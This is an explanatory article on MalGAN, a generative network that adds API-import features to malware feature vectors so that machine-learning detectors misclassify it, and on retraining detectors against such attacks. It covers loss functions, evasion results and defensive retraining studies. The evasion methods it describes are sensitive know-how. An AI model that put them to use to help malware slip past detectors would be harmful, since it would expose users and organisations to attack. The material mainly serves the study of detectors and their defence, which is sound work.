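# Retraining malware detectors against generative feature-adding attackers such as MalGAN

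## How malware detectors read programs and how added features mislead them

Malware is software written to do harm, such as a virus, a worm or ransomware. For a long time antivirus products recognised it mainly by signatures, which are byte sequences, file hashes or strings that match malware already in the vendor's database. Signatures are fast, but *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) notes that malware authors can get round them by modifying their code. Vendors therefore turned to machine learning, which can flag programs that match nothing on record. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) lists Windows Defender, Avast and Cylance among the products that use it.

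Machine-learning detectors make mistakes that an attacker can search for. An adversarial example is a malware sample whose features the attacker has altered so that a detector classifies it as benign. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) described MalGAN, a neural network that learns which harmless features to add to produce such examples. The defender can respond by retraining the detector on MalGAN's output, and the attacker can then retrain MalGAN. Hu and Tan studied this exchange on lists of program features rather than on working programs.

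### From a program to a vector

A Windows program opens files and network connections by calling operating system functions, which together make up an application programming interface (API). The program file contains a table of the functions it imports. This table gives a fair hint of the program's purpose, since a text editor has little use for the functions that ransomware needs.

To turn the table into numbers, Hu and Tan fix a list of M API functions and give every program a binary feature vector with M positions. Position d is one if the program calls function d and zero if it does not. Hu and Tan used 160 functions. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, used all 22,761 different API calls they found in about 55,000 Windows files. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*,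 used all 2,713 imports that appeared in their 3,799 files. The average malware sample in that last collection has 111 ones, so about 96% of its vector is zeros.

The vector does not record the order of the calls or how often the program makes them. If the features come from the import table, a function is marked as a one even if the program never uses it. Other detectors use much more information. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows file with 2,568 numbers that cover its headers, strings, digital signature and byte statistics, among other things.

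### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to turn a vector into a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the program is to be malware. Logistic regression is the easiest kind to follow. It has a weight w for each feature, adds up the weights of the features that are present together with a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

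score = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_M x_M), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

In a simple case, features common in malware end up with positive weights and features common in benign software with negative ones. Suppose b is −1 and a sample has three suspicious imports with a weight of 1.5 each. The sum is 3.5 and the score is 0.97. Adding four features with a weight of −1 each lowers the sum to −0.5 and the score to 0.38, although all three suspicious imports are still there. Neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) combine features in more complicated ways, but they can also learn to treat the presence of a feature as evidence that a program is benign.

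The detector flags a program when its score reaches a threshold that the defender sets. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malware samples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign programs it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. For example, the baseline model for *EMBER* (2018), an earlier dataset by Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, caught at least 92.99% of the malware at a threshold of 0.871 and flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign files. With a lower threshold, which let the false-positive rate rise to just under 1%, it caught over 98.2% of the malware.

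A company that scans a million benign files would get up to 1,000 false alarms at the strict setting and up to 10,000 at the loose one. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Their untuned benchmark model, tested on files from late 2024, detected 94.48% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Research detectors that work from API calls alone can be much further from practical use. The ordinary neural network that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained flagged 8.2% of benign files and missed 8.1% of malware.

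A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. A detector that flagged every file would catch all malware, altered or not, but would be unusable. So a retrained detector that scores 100% on attacked samples may still flag too many benign files to be useful.

Studies of attacks often report an evasion rate instead, which is the share of attacked malware samples that the detector labels benign. It equals 100% minus the detection rate on those samples. Unless the researchers first exclude malware that the detector already missed, the evasion rate counts those misses as successful attacks. In experiments by Dautartas and colleagues, adding 20 random imports gave an evasion rate of 12.8%, but the detector had already missed 12.5% of malware without any attack.

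### Why attackers add features and do not remove them

An attacker who alters an image only has to keep people from noticing the change, but one who alters malware has to keep it working. Aryal and colleagues write that a change must preserve both the file's ability to run and what the file does. Hu and Tan give the example of WriteFile, the function a Windows program uses to write to a file. Removing it stops the program from writing normally and may break the malware. Adding a function that the program never uses does not affect what the program does.

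Researchers therefore usually assume an addition-only attack, which may turn zeros into ones in the feature vector but never ones into zeros. (Whether a working file can always match the altered vector is a separate matter.) Al-Dujaili and colleagues write the set of vectors open to the attacker as

S(x) = { x̄ ∈ {0,1}^m : x AND x̄ = x },

that is, every vector that keeps all the ones of the original x. With three features, malware at [1,0,0] can stay where it is or move to [1,1,0], [1,0,1] or [1,1,1]. Malware at [0,1,1] can only stay or move to [1,1,1].

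Under this definition, the number of possible vectors doubles with every zero in the original, so the average malware sample used by Dautartas and colleagues, with about 2,600 zeros, has around 10^783 of them. Neither side can try them all, so the attacker needs some guide to the useful additions, and the defender cannot train on every possible result. If some benign program has the vector [1,1,1], the attacker can also give that vector to both malware samples in the small example. A detector that uses only these three features must then either miss the malware or flag the benign program.

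An attacker with full access to a model can often evade it by adding features. The neural network of Al-Dujaili and colleagues missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, but an attack with no limit on the number of added features reached an evasion rate of 99.7%. A more limited method, which added one feature at a time for at most 50 steps, reached 41.7%. Some detectors have been evaded with far fewer changes. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) reports that changing a single bit of the feature vector, equivalent to adding one API call, could get past a real-world machine-learning detector.

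Dautartas and colleagues measured how much the choice of added features contributes to an attack. Their detector combines random forests and logistic regression to sort programs into malware and five kinds of benign software. Their attack uses a generative neural network to rank the imports a sample lacks by how much each would help it pass as one of the benign kinds, then adds the highest-ranked ones. For comparison, they also tested adding the imports most common in the chosen benign category and adding imports picked at random.

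| Imports added | Detection rate, network's choice | Detection rate, most common benign imports | Detection rate, random imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 50 | 5.4% | 49.5% | 85.3% |

The figures are averages over 20 runs, each tested on only about 100 malware samples, and the results varied widely. With 20 imports selected by the network, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points. The 30% is therefore approximate, but the gap between selected and random imports is far too wide to be due to chance. Dautartas and colleagues conclude that which imports are added matters more than how many. The number also matters when the imports are chosen sensibly, since adding 50 common benign imports hid about half of the malware.

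### What the attacker knows

An attacker who could inspect the detector could easily choose which features to add. In the logistic regression above, they would only need to look up the most negative weights. Hu and Tan assume a harder situation. Detectors sit inside antivirus products or on a vendor's servers, so the attacker can submit programs and see the verdicts, but has no access to the model or its parameters and does not know the model's type. The attacker does know which features the detector uses. Hu and Tan argue that this is realistic because an attacker can identify the features by submitting test programs and watching which changes affect the verdict.

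Hu and Tan call such a target a black-box detector, and Louthánová and colleagues also class MalGAN as a black-box attack. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines the terms differently. A black-box attacker can query the system but otherwise knows little or nothing about it, a white-box attacker knows everything, and an attacker who knows the feature representation falls between them, in the gray-box range. Dautartas and colleagues use the term "grey-box" for their own attacker, who knows the features and also has representative training data. The assumptions matter more than the labels, and one of Hu and Tan's favors the attacker, because they set no limit on the number of verdicts the attacker may collect.

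An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts cannot compute its gradient, which measures how much the detector's score would change with a small change in each feature. In MalGAN, the attacker therefore trains a second neural network, called the substitute detector, to imitate the black-box detector and uses the substitute's gradients instead.

### Generative adversarial networks

The last three letters of MalGAN stand for generative adversarial network, a method that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It sets two neural networks against each other. A generator G turns random noise z into artificial samples, such as images. A discriminator D receives real and generated samples and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between them: an update to D makes it better at telling the two kinds apart, and an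 update to G then makes D's mistakes more likely. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to police and counterfeiters. In symbols, D tries to maximise and G to minimise

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second. They proved that if both networks have unlimited capacity and D reaches its best response at every step, the generated samples end up with the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than answer ½ every time. Real networks do not meet those conditions. Too much training of G against an unchanged D can even make the generator collapse onto a few outputs. MalGAN borrows the arrangement for a different end, since its generator starts from an existing malware vector as well as noise and needs only a benign verdict.

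### Adversarial retraining

The defender's side of the cycle also comes from work on images. Adversarial retraining means putting adversarial examples into the training data under their correct label, here "malware", and fitting the model again. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the idea practical with a fast way of producing such examples. They gave clean and altered images equal weight in training and kept producing new altered images against the current state of the model. On handwritten digits, the model's error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Al-Dujaili and colleagues carried the approach over to addition-only attacks on malware detectors. For a detector with parameters θ and a loss L that measures its error, they look for

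min over θ of the average of [ max over x̄ in S(x) of L(θ, x̄, malware) ],

with the ordinary loss on benign programs added. The inner maximum stands for the most damaging additions against the detector as it currently is, and the outer minimum for the defender's adjustment to them. In practice, training can only approximate the inner maximum. NIST counts adversarial training among the most promising defences against evasion, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually costs some accuracy on unaltered data.

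An antivirus vendor that gathers a batch of attacked malware and retrains on it once has a weaker defence. Every sample in the batch comes from an attack on the old detector, and the samples aren't updated as the detector changes. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and it asks for tests against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. For MalGAN, the obvious adaptive attack is to train the generator again. A detector can learn to catch the generator output it trained on, and this attack tests whether it also catches what the generator produces after more training.

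## How MalGAN learns which features to add

MalGAN trains two neural networks together, the substitute detector and a generator. The generator selects features to add to a malware sample and learns from the substitute's gradients.

### From a malware vector to an altered one

The generator's input is a malware vector m followed by a noise vector z of random numbers between 0 and 1. Hu and Tan used 160 features and 10 noise values, so the input has 170 numbers. It passes through a hidden layer of 256 units to an output layer with one unit per feature. The sigmoid function σ turns each output into a number between 0 and 1, giving a vector o with 160 entries. The higher an entry is, the more likely the generator is to add that feature.

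Entries of o above 0.5 become ones and the rest become zeros, which gives a binary vector o′. The altered sample is

m′ = m OR o′,

with a one wherever m or o′ has a one. Suppose there are only four features, the malware is 1000 and the generator outputs (0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6). The cut at 0.5 turns this output into 0101, and the altered vector is 1101. The low value in the first position has no effect, because the OR keeps every one that the malware already had. The attack is therefore addition-only by construction.

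The cut causes a problem in training. If the 0.9 in the example changes to 0.89, the altered vector stays exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and the generator has nothing to learn from. For training, Hu and Tan replace the altered vector with a smooth stand-in,

G(m, z) = max(m, o),

which takes the larger of the two values in each position. In the example this is (1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6). Where the malware has a zero, the generator's own output comes through, and a gradient can flow back to it from the substitute detector. Where the malware has a one, the maximum is 1 whatever the generator does, and no gradient flows. Applying the 0.5 cut to the stand-in gives m′ again.

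The noise is meant to let the generator produce several altered versions of one malware sample. However, MalGAN's training does not measure how varied they are, so a generator that ignores the noise and always adds the same features to a given sample can do just as well.

### The two losses and the training loop

The substitute detector has 160 inputs, a hidden layer of 256 units and a single output D(x), which estimates the probability that the vector x is malware. Its loss is

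L_D = −E[log(1 − D(x))] − E[log D(x)],

where the first average runs over the programs that the black-box detector passed as benign and the second over those it flagged. The generator's loss is

L_G = E[log D(G(m, z))],

averaged over real malware samples and random noise. It falls when the substitute gives the altered malware a lower probability of being malicious. Hu and Tan train the two networks together by repeating five steps:

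1. Draw a small batch of malware and run it through the generator.
2. Draw a batch of benign programs, sized so that the mix matches the whole dataset.
3. Submit the altered malware and the benign programs to the black-box detector and record its verdicts.
4. Adjust the substitute's weights to lower L_D on those verdicts.
5. Adjust the generator's weights to lower L_G.

The attacker trains the substitute on the black-box detector's classifications, despite knowing the true labels. An altered sample that evades the detector is therefore labeled benign, and the substitute learns where the detector makes mistakes. Benign programs that the detector wrongly flags also help, because they contain features that the generator should avoid adding. Since all the altered samples are malware, true labels would train the substitute to classify every one as malware, including those that evade the detector.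 Its gradients would then steer the generator away from additions that work.

In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the discriminator keeps getting better at detecting the generator's output. MalGAN's substitute detector only gets better at predicting the black-box detector's verdicts, so if the black-box detector labels nearly everything benign, the substitute learns to do the same. Because the training batches contain no unaltered malware, a successful attack leaves the substitute few "malware" verdicts to learn from, and its gradients may become less reliable. The detection rate in Hu and Tan's training runs did fluctuate as it fell to zero, though they attribute this to the general instability of such networks.

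### Additions cost the generator nothing

The generator's loss depends only on the substitute's output. It contains no term for the number of features added, so any addition that lowers the substitute's score, even slightly, reduces the loss. Al-Ahmadi and Al-Eyead (2022), in *GAN-based Approach to Crafting Adversarial Malware Examples against a Heterogeneous Ensemble Classifier*, list this as a weakness of MalGAN because they think too many changes may stop the malware from working.

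A linear detector with four features shows the effect. Its weights are +4, −1.5, −1.5 and −2, its constant is −1, and it flags a program when the sum is 0 or more. In this example, the substitute has copied the detector perfectly, so D is σ of the sum.

| Vector | Sum | Verdict | Generator's loss, log D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 (original malware) | 3 | flagged | −0.05 |
| 1101 (two features added) | −0.5 | passed | −0.97 |
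| 1111 (all three added) | −2 | passed | −2.13 |

The suspicious first feature is present in every row. Two additions are enough for the malware to evade the detector, but the third lowers the loss by another 1.15, more than the first two did together. This happens because the derivative of log D with respect to a feature is the feature's weight times (1 − D). If the weight is negative, the derivative is always negative, so training pushes the generator to add the feature even when the sample already evades the detector. The factor (1 − D) is 0.05 for the original malware and 0.88 for the vector with all three additions, so the gradient towards adding more features is strongest after the attack has succeeded.

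The surplus is somewhat useful to an attacker because a substitute is never a perfect copy of the detector, and a sample far on the benign side of the boundary will still pass if the copy is slightly wrong. The surplus also makes up for the difference between the smooth stand-in and the real altered vector. In the earlier example, the stand-in (1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6) has a sum of 0.15 and the detector would flag it, while the binary vector 1101 passes.

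The generator has to learn which features to avoid, because adding a feature with a positive weight raises the loss. In a nonlinear detector, whether a feature raises the loss can depend on what else the program contains. A trained generator may still add dozens of features when a few would be enough. Hu and Tan do not report how many MalGAN added.

### Results of the first attack

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs from malwr.com, a website that ran uploaded files and published reports on their behaviour. They report that about 30% of the programs were malware, although *Black-Box Attacks against RNN Based Malware Detection Algorithms* (Hu and Tan, 2018) gives 70% for a collection of the same size from the same site. They attacked six detectors: a random forest, logistic regression, a single decision tree, a support vector machine (which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between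 the two classes), a neural network, and a vote among these five.

In one set-up, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same 80% of the programs. In the other, each trained on its own 40%. Both set-ups used the remaining 20% for testing. MalGAN trained for up to 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and Hu and Tan kept the version with the lowest detection rate on a separate validation set. The table gives detection rates on the test malware before and after the attack.

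| Detector | Shared data, before | Shared data, after | Separate data, before | Separate data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
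| Vote | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

Only the tree-based detectors caught more than 0.01% of the altered malware. According to Hu and Tan, this is because logistic regression and support vector machines resemble neural networks, so the substitute can copy them very closely, while trees work differently. The voting ensemble's detection rate fell to zero because most of its members were easily copied detectors.

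The results on separate data matter more, since an attacker is unlikely to have the vendor's training set. Hu and Tan expect real attacks to fall between the two set-ups, because attackers and vendors collect some of their samples from the same public sources. This may overestimate the attacker's success, because even the separate training sets came from one website, and an attacker with older or less typical samples could do worse than in either set-up. Hu and Tan also give no false-positive rates, so we can't tell whether the six detectors would have been usable.

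The attack needed roughly 1.3 million verdicts to bring the random forest's detection rate down to about zero by around the 40th epoch. In the shared set-up, with 30% malware and a quarter of the training data set aside for validation, each epoch covers about 32,000 malware samples. Each sample gets a new set of additions every epoch and needs a new verdict. Aryal and colleagues note that having to use the detector in training is inconvenient for attackers.

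Later re-runs of MalGAN were less successful at evading detectors. *Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) trained it for only 20 epochs on 20,000 programs, and eight detectors caught between 0.43% and 61.31% of the altered test malware. *LSGAN-AT* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used about 6,000 programs and 128 features, and seven detectors caught between 10% and 74%. Both teams presented rival generators and may have tuned MalGAN less carefully than their own. But the near-zero detection rates reported in 2017 depend on the data, the detector and the amount of training.

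### The comparison with a gradient-based attack

An attacker with a substitute detector could also skip the generator and follow the substitute's gradients separately for each malware sample. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues had attacked Android malware detectors this way in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), with full access to the target neural network. Their data contained 129,013 apps and 545,333 possible features. They added only features that an app declares in its manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, because each addition takes one extra line there and does not interfere with the code. Hu and Tan cite misclassification rates between 40% and 84% for this attack.

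The method adds one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature most likely to change the verdict to benign, and it stops when the sample is classified as benign or no useful feature is left. Hu and Tan used it against a black-box random forest, with gradients from a substitute network they had trained on the original training set. The attack barely worked, as the forest still detected 93.52% of the altered training samples and 90.96% of the altered test samples.

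They then retrained the substitute at every step on the altered samples produced so far. This lowered detection to 46.18% on the training samples, but it stayed at 90.12% on the test samples. Hu and Tan conclude that altered malware soon looks unlike anything in the original training data, so the substitute no longer imitates the forest well on the samples the attack depends on. Retraining corrected this only for the samples it used. They credit MalGAN's success to the greater capacity of its generator, which learns a general rule for altering malware.

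However, the experiment does not isolate the generator's contribution, because the gradient-based attack stops as soon as a sample passes as benign, while MalGAN keeps pushing samples further to the benign side. Hu and Tan do not specify whether the gradient-based attack stopped based on the substitute's classification. If it did, many of its samples would have ended up just past the substitute's boundary, where small errors in how the substitute copies the detector matter most.

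A fixed substitute can also work much better than it did here. Dautartas and colleagues trained theirs once, on unaltered programs, and froze it. With enough imports added, their attack still hid nearly all the malware from a detector that includes random forests. Their substitute learned from the detector's full probabilities, which carry much more information than plain verdicts, and its accuracy reached 84.6%, only 0.7 percentage points below the detector's. Their generator also learned from examples of real benign software. So the failure of the gradient-based attack was probably due as much to the quality of the substitute as to the lack of a generator.

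### What later generators changed

Several later designs keep MalGAN's basic arrangement but replace its loss. To make training steadier and the examples more effective, Wang and colleagues use a least-squares loss, in which the generator minimises the average of ½D² instead of the average of log D. In the linear example, this loss falls from 0.45 to 0.07 with the two additions that get the malware past the detector, and then only to 0.01 with the third. It still doesn't penalise additions, but unnecessary ones lower it much less than they lower log D.

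Wang and colleagues also gave the generator three hidden layers instead of MalGAN's one, and changed the functions inside both networks so that gradients pass through more easily. To separate the effects of the two changes, they tested all four combinations against seven detectors. The detection rates on altered malware, averaged over the seven detectors, were as follows.

| | MalGAN's loss | Least-squares loss |
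|---|---|---|
| MalGAN's networks | 34.9% | 21.9% |
| New networks | 9.7% | 8.9% |

Wang and colleagues say the new networks made most of the difference, and the new loss added little once they were in place. The data are a weak point. The malware came from VirusShare, a general repository, and the benign programs came from AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps, yet the most important features were Windows functions. The detectors may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart, which would make them easier to mislead than ordinary malware detectors.

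Hoang and colleagues combine the least-squares loss with a second detector. As in MalGAN, the substitute detector learns from the black-box detector's labels. The second detector learns to distinguish real benign programs from the generator's output, and the generator has to evade both. In principle, this discourages additions that no benign program would have, even if the black-box detector would label the result benign. Hoang and colleagues report lower detection rates than MalGAN's on all eight of their detectors.

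According to Louthánová and colleagues, another variant, Improved MalGAN, trains on a single malware sample and uses different lists of API functions for the generator and the detector, whereas the original MalGAN uses the same list for both.

Other researchers tried to limit the number of additions. Shahpasand, Hamey and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on mobile malware detection*, set a threshold on how far the generator may change a sample and still evaded detection in 99% of attempts on Android data. Al-Ahmadi and Al-Eyead raised MalGAN's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8, so that the generator adds only the features with the highest outputs, and also chose the number of training epochs to limit additions. Neither of their changes sets a firm limit, since a generator can learn to output 0.9 for many features. With both changes, five detectors caught between 26.8% and 42.8% of the altered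 malware. Using a Wasserstein loss, another alternative meant to stabilise training, lowered this to between 12.4% and 19.2%.

A more direct remedy is to penalize each addition. In their 2018 paper, Hu and Tan did this for detectors that read the sequence of a program's API calls. After each original call, their generator can insert another call or choose a "null" option that inserts nothing, and the loss falls as the probability of the null option rises. Detection on test malware still dropped from above 90% to between 0.5% and 3%.

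How well a penalty on added features works depends on the rest of the loss. In the linear example with MalGAN's log D, a fixed penalty per feature gives the lowest total loss when all three features are added if the penalty is below about 0.69, and when none are added if it is above. With the least-squares loss, any penalty between about 0.07 and 0.19 gives the lowest total loss when exactly the two needed features are added.

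Dautartas and colleagues restrict additions with both a penalty during training and a fixed limit afterward. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short random code and builds its output from that code. Its loss includes a penalty that grows with the number of proposed additions, along with terms for resembling real benign software and for getting the intended verdict from the substitute. After training, the attacker adds only a fixed number of the top-ranked imports. The substitute receives the rounded vector instead of MalGAN's smooth stand-in, and only the gradient calculation ignores the rounding.

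## Retraining the detector once on the generator's output

A defender with a copy of MalGAN can use it to make training data, by training the generator against the current detector and running malware through it. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, set out one-time retraining for an attack that edits Windows files by trial and error. The same steps work for feature vectors:

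1. Split the programs into training, validation and test sets that share no program.
2. Train the detector on the unaltered training programs.
3. Attack the detector with the training malware and keep the adversarial examples.
4. Train the detector again on the unaltered programs and the adversarial examples together, with every adversarial example labelled as malware.
5. Test the new detector on unaltered and altered versions of the test malware.

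If test malware is included in step 3, the detector may recognise it from its original features, and the result will look better than it should. The generator also needs its own set of programs to train on, as in Hu and Tan's set-up where the generator and detector are trained on separate data.

### Choosing the adversarial examples

Retraining on more adversarial examples does not always improve detection much, because the examples may be too alike. *Phantomware* (2026), which describes a way of generating training data for new malware campaigns, reports that 11 attacks on real files produced between 2 and 155 adversarial examples per malware family. One attack produced 49 examples for a family called Vflooder, but they were too similar to improve detection much. MalGAN can produce any number of outputs from one malware sample, but they are identical if its generator ignores its noise input.

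In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse and colleagues retrained Android detectors with 20, 100 or 250 adversarial examples and then attacked them again. For a network whose training batches contained 30% malware, 100 examples lowered the evasion rate from 73% to 67%, but 250 raised it to as much as 79%. With 50% malware in the batches, only 250 examples lowered the evasion rate, from 69% to 68%. Grosse and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

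The proportion of adversarial examples in the training data also matters. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found in experiments with image classifiers that including 4 altered images in each batch of 32 raised accuracy on the most lightly altered test images from 31.5% to 71.7%, without reducing accuracy on clean ones. Raising the proportion above half brought no significant gain and lowered clean accuracy by up to another 1%. The best proportion for malware may be different, but half is a sensible upper limit to start from.

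Retraining on wrongly labelled adversarial examples can make a detector much easier to evade. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) added adversarial malware labelled as benign to a detector's training data. The mislabelled files made up only 0.5% of the data but raised the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%. A vendor could make this mistake if it labels new files with its current detector, because that detector classifies successful adversarial examples as benign.

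### Resetting the threshold and measuring again

Retraining changes the scores of all programs, so the old threshold may no longer give the same false-positive rate. To reset it, the defender scores benign programs that the detector has not trained on. For a false-positive rate of 1% on 10,000 such programs, the threshold goes just below the 100th-highest score. The defender then measures how much altered and unaltered malware the detector catches at that threshold, and checks the false-positive rate on another set of benign programs.

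False positives can rise after retraining because the generator makes malware look benign. Al-Dujaili and colleagues explain the increases in their own experiments this way. If altered malware has the same vector as a benign program, the detector can only flag both or neither. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites an experiment in which adversarial training raised the false-positive rate to as much as 85%.

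*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of defences that use generative adversarial networks, recommends much the same evidence. Researchers who claim that training has hardened a detector should state what the attacker knows and how much it can change, and report results on unaltered data. Preferably, they should also test the detector against an adaptive attack or one it has not seen. Only 6.9% of the 231 experimental studies in the review repeated their runs.

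### LSGAN-AT

Wang and colleagues built their least-squares generator to supply examples for retraining, and named the combined method LSGAN-AT, where AT stands for adversarial training. They ran 3,733 malware samples and 2,357 benign programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. They observed 265 API functions and used 128 of them as features. They assigned 40% of the data to the generator, 40% to the detector and 20% to testing. After retraining, the detector recognised 65.33% of the generator's altered test malware and 97.03% of unaltered malware.

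They also compared three sources of altered malware with three retrained detectors. Besides their own generator and MalGAN, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows a model's gradient in small steps, and TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean data against robustness. The table gives detection rates on altered test malware.

| Source of altered malware | Detector retrained with LSGAN | Detector retrained with MalGAN | Detector trained with TRADES |
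|---|---|---|---|
| LSGAN | 65.33% | 40.88% | 51.75% |
| MalGAN | 52.20% | 51.46% | 51.90% |
| PGD | 69.45% | 64.89% | 68.50% |

Retraining with LSGAN helped most against LSGAN. Against MalGAN, the three detectors were less than one percentage point apart, so the choice of training examples made almost no difference. An ordinary neural network had caught 1.09% of LSGAN's altered malware and 36.50% of MalGAN's. The detector retrained with LSGAN caught 64 percentage points more of LSGAN's malware than that network did, and 16 points more of MalGAN's. This comparison is rough because the retrained detector has a different design and Wang and colleagues give no results for it before retraining.

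The PGD results may not apply to real programs. Wang and colleagues limited PGD's changes to 0.3, which is too small to raise a zero past the usual threshold of 0.5, so these examples are probably not valid binary vectors.

The test set also seems to have been very small. A fifth of the data would be 1,218 programs, but the published percentages fit a test set of 274 malware samples and 89 benign programs. With 274 samples, the margin of error on the 65.33% is about 6 percentage points.

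Choosing 128 features probably made the result look better than it was. Wang and colleagues tested five feature counts, and the detection rates on altered malware were 39.05% with 32 features, 40.88% with 64, 65.33% with 128, 54.01% with 256 and 38.32% with 265. They say they also chose 128 to match MalGAN's feature count. But the 65.33% in this comparison is also their main test result, which suggests they used the test data to choose the number of features. The drop of almost 16 points between 256 and 265 features also suggests the results are unstable.

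Before retraining, the seven ordinary detectors that Wang and colleagues compared flagged between 13.48% and 29.21% of benign programs. Even the lowest of these rates would mean about 135,000 false alarms on a million benign files. Wang and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for the retrained detector, so its 65.33% result could come with even more false alarms. Their malware and benign programs also came from different sources, which further weakens these results.

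Wang and colleagues do not describe retraining a generator against the retrained detector, so the figures in the table appear to measure detection of examples from frozen generators. The detector retrained on MalGAN's output still missed nearly half of the malware that MalGAN altered.

### VGAE-MalGAN

*IoT-based Android Malware Detection Using Graph Neural Network With Adversarial Defense* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) adapts MalGAN to detectors that represent an app as a graph. Each node is an API function, and an edge joins two functions that appear in the same block of code. The generator is a variational graph autoencoder, so the attack is called VGAE-MalGAN. The generator adds only edges that already occur somewhere in the collected apps, and it keeps all the edges of the original malware. The attack therefore only makes additions, using nodes and edges instead of single features.

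Yumlembam and colleagues tested two detectors, one that uses only the graph and one that also uses the permissions and other declarations in the app's manifest. The apps came from Drebin, which has 5,560 malware samples and 50,901 benign apps, and CICMalDroid, which has 12,152 malware samples and 3,696 benign apps. They added the generated graphs to the original data and retrained both detectors.

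| Dataset and detector | Detection before attack | Detection under attack | Detection after retraining | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, graph only | 79.91% | 52.50% | 70.96% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Drebin, graph and manifest | 91.08% | 65.64% | 91.01% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CICMalDroid, graph only | 97.23% | 11.33% | 96.44% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| CICMalDroid, graph and manifest | 98.60% | 47.72% | 98.46% | 2.7% | 4.1% |

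Yumlembam and colleagues do not report false-positive rates, so the last two columns are calculated from the detection rates, the precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and the sizes of the test sets, which contain 30% of each dataset. False positives rose in all four cases, by about a quarter to a half.

After retraining, detection rates appear to recover almost completely, except for the graph-only detector on Drebin. However, Yumlembam and colleagues do not say whether the test malware was altered. Their accuracy figures fit the original proportions of malware and benign apps, so the test set cannot have contained both the original malware and an altered copy of every sample. They compare the results with those from before the attack, which suggests that they used the unaltered test set. If so, the 96.44% on CICMalDroid shows only that the retrained detector still catches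 unaltered malware, and we don't know how much altered malware it would catch. They did not train the generator again against the retrained detectors.

### Examples made in advance depend on the threshold

An attack that stops as soon as a sample evades the detector produces examples suited to one threshold. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) dealt with this problem in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* when they retrained a detector that adapts every month to newer malware. Their attack, MalGuise, changes a Windows file's code by redirecting function calls. It searches through possible changes until the detector's score falls below the threshold.

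Suppose a malware file scores 0.95, the threshold is 0.9, and the attack's search stops when the score reaches, say, 0.88. If the defender later lowers the threshold to 0.7, the detector flags the altered file again, but the training data contain no example of the larger changes needed to get below 0.7. Li and colleagues therefore ran the attack at three thresholds, for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and trained on the successful examples from all three.

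MalGAN keeps adding features after a sample evades the detector, but the detector's threshold still affects it because MalGAN trains its substitute detector on the detector's verdicts. A program that scores 0.8 is labeled benign at a threshold of 0.9 and malware at 0.7, so the substitute learns a different boundary at each threshold. A defender who expects to change the threshold should therefore train generators at several thresholds.

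To measure the effect of retraining, Li and colleagues ran a new attack against each detector, using only malware that all nine detectors in their study had caught beforehand. Otherwise, a detector that catches only the most obvious malware might seem more robust than one that also catches difficult samples. These shared sets contained 54 to 541 samples, depending on the month and threshold.

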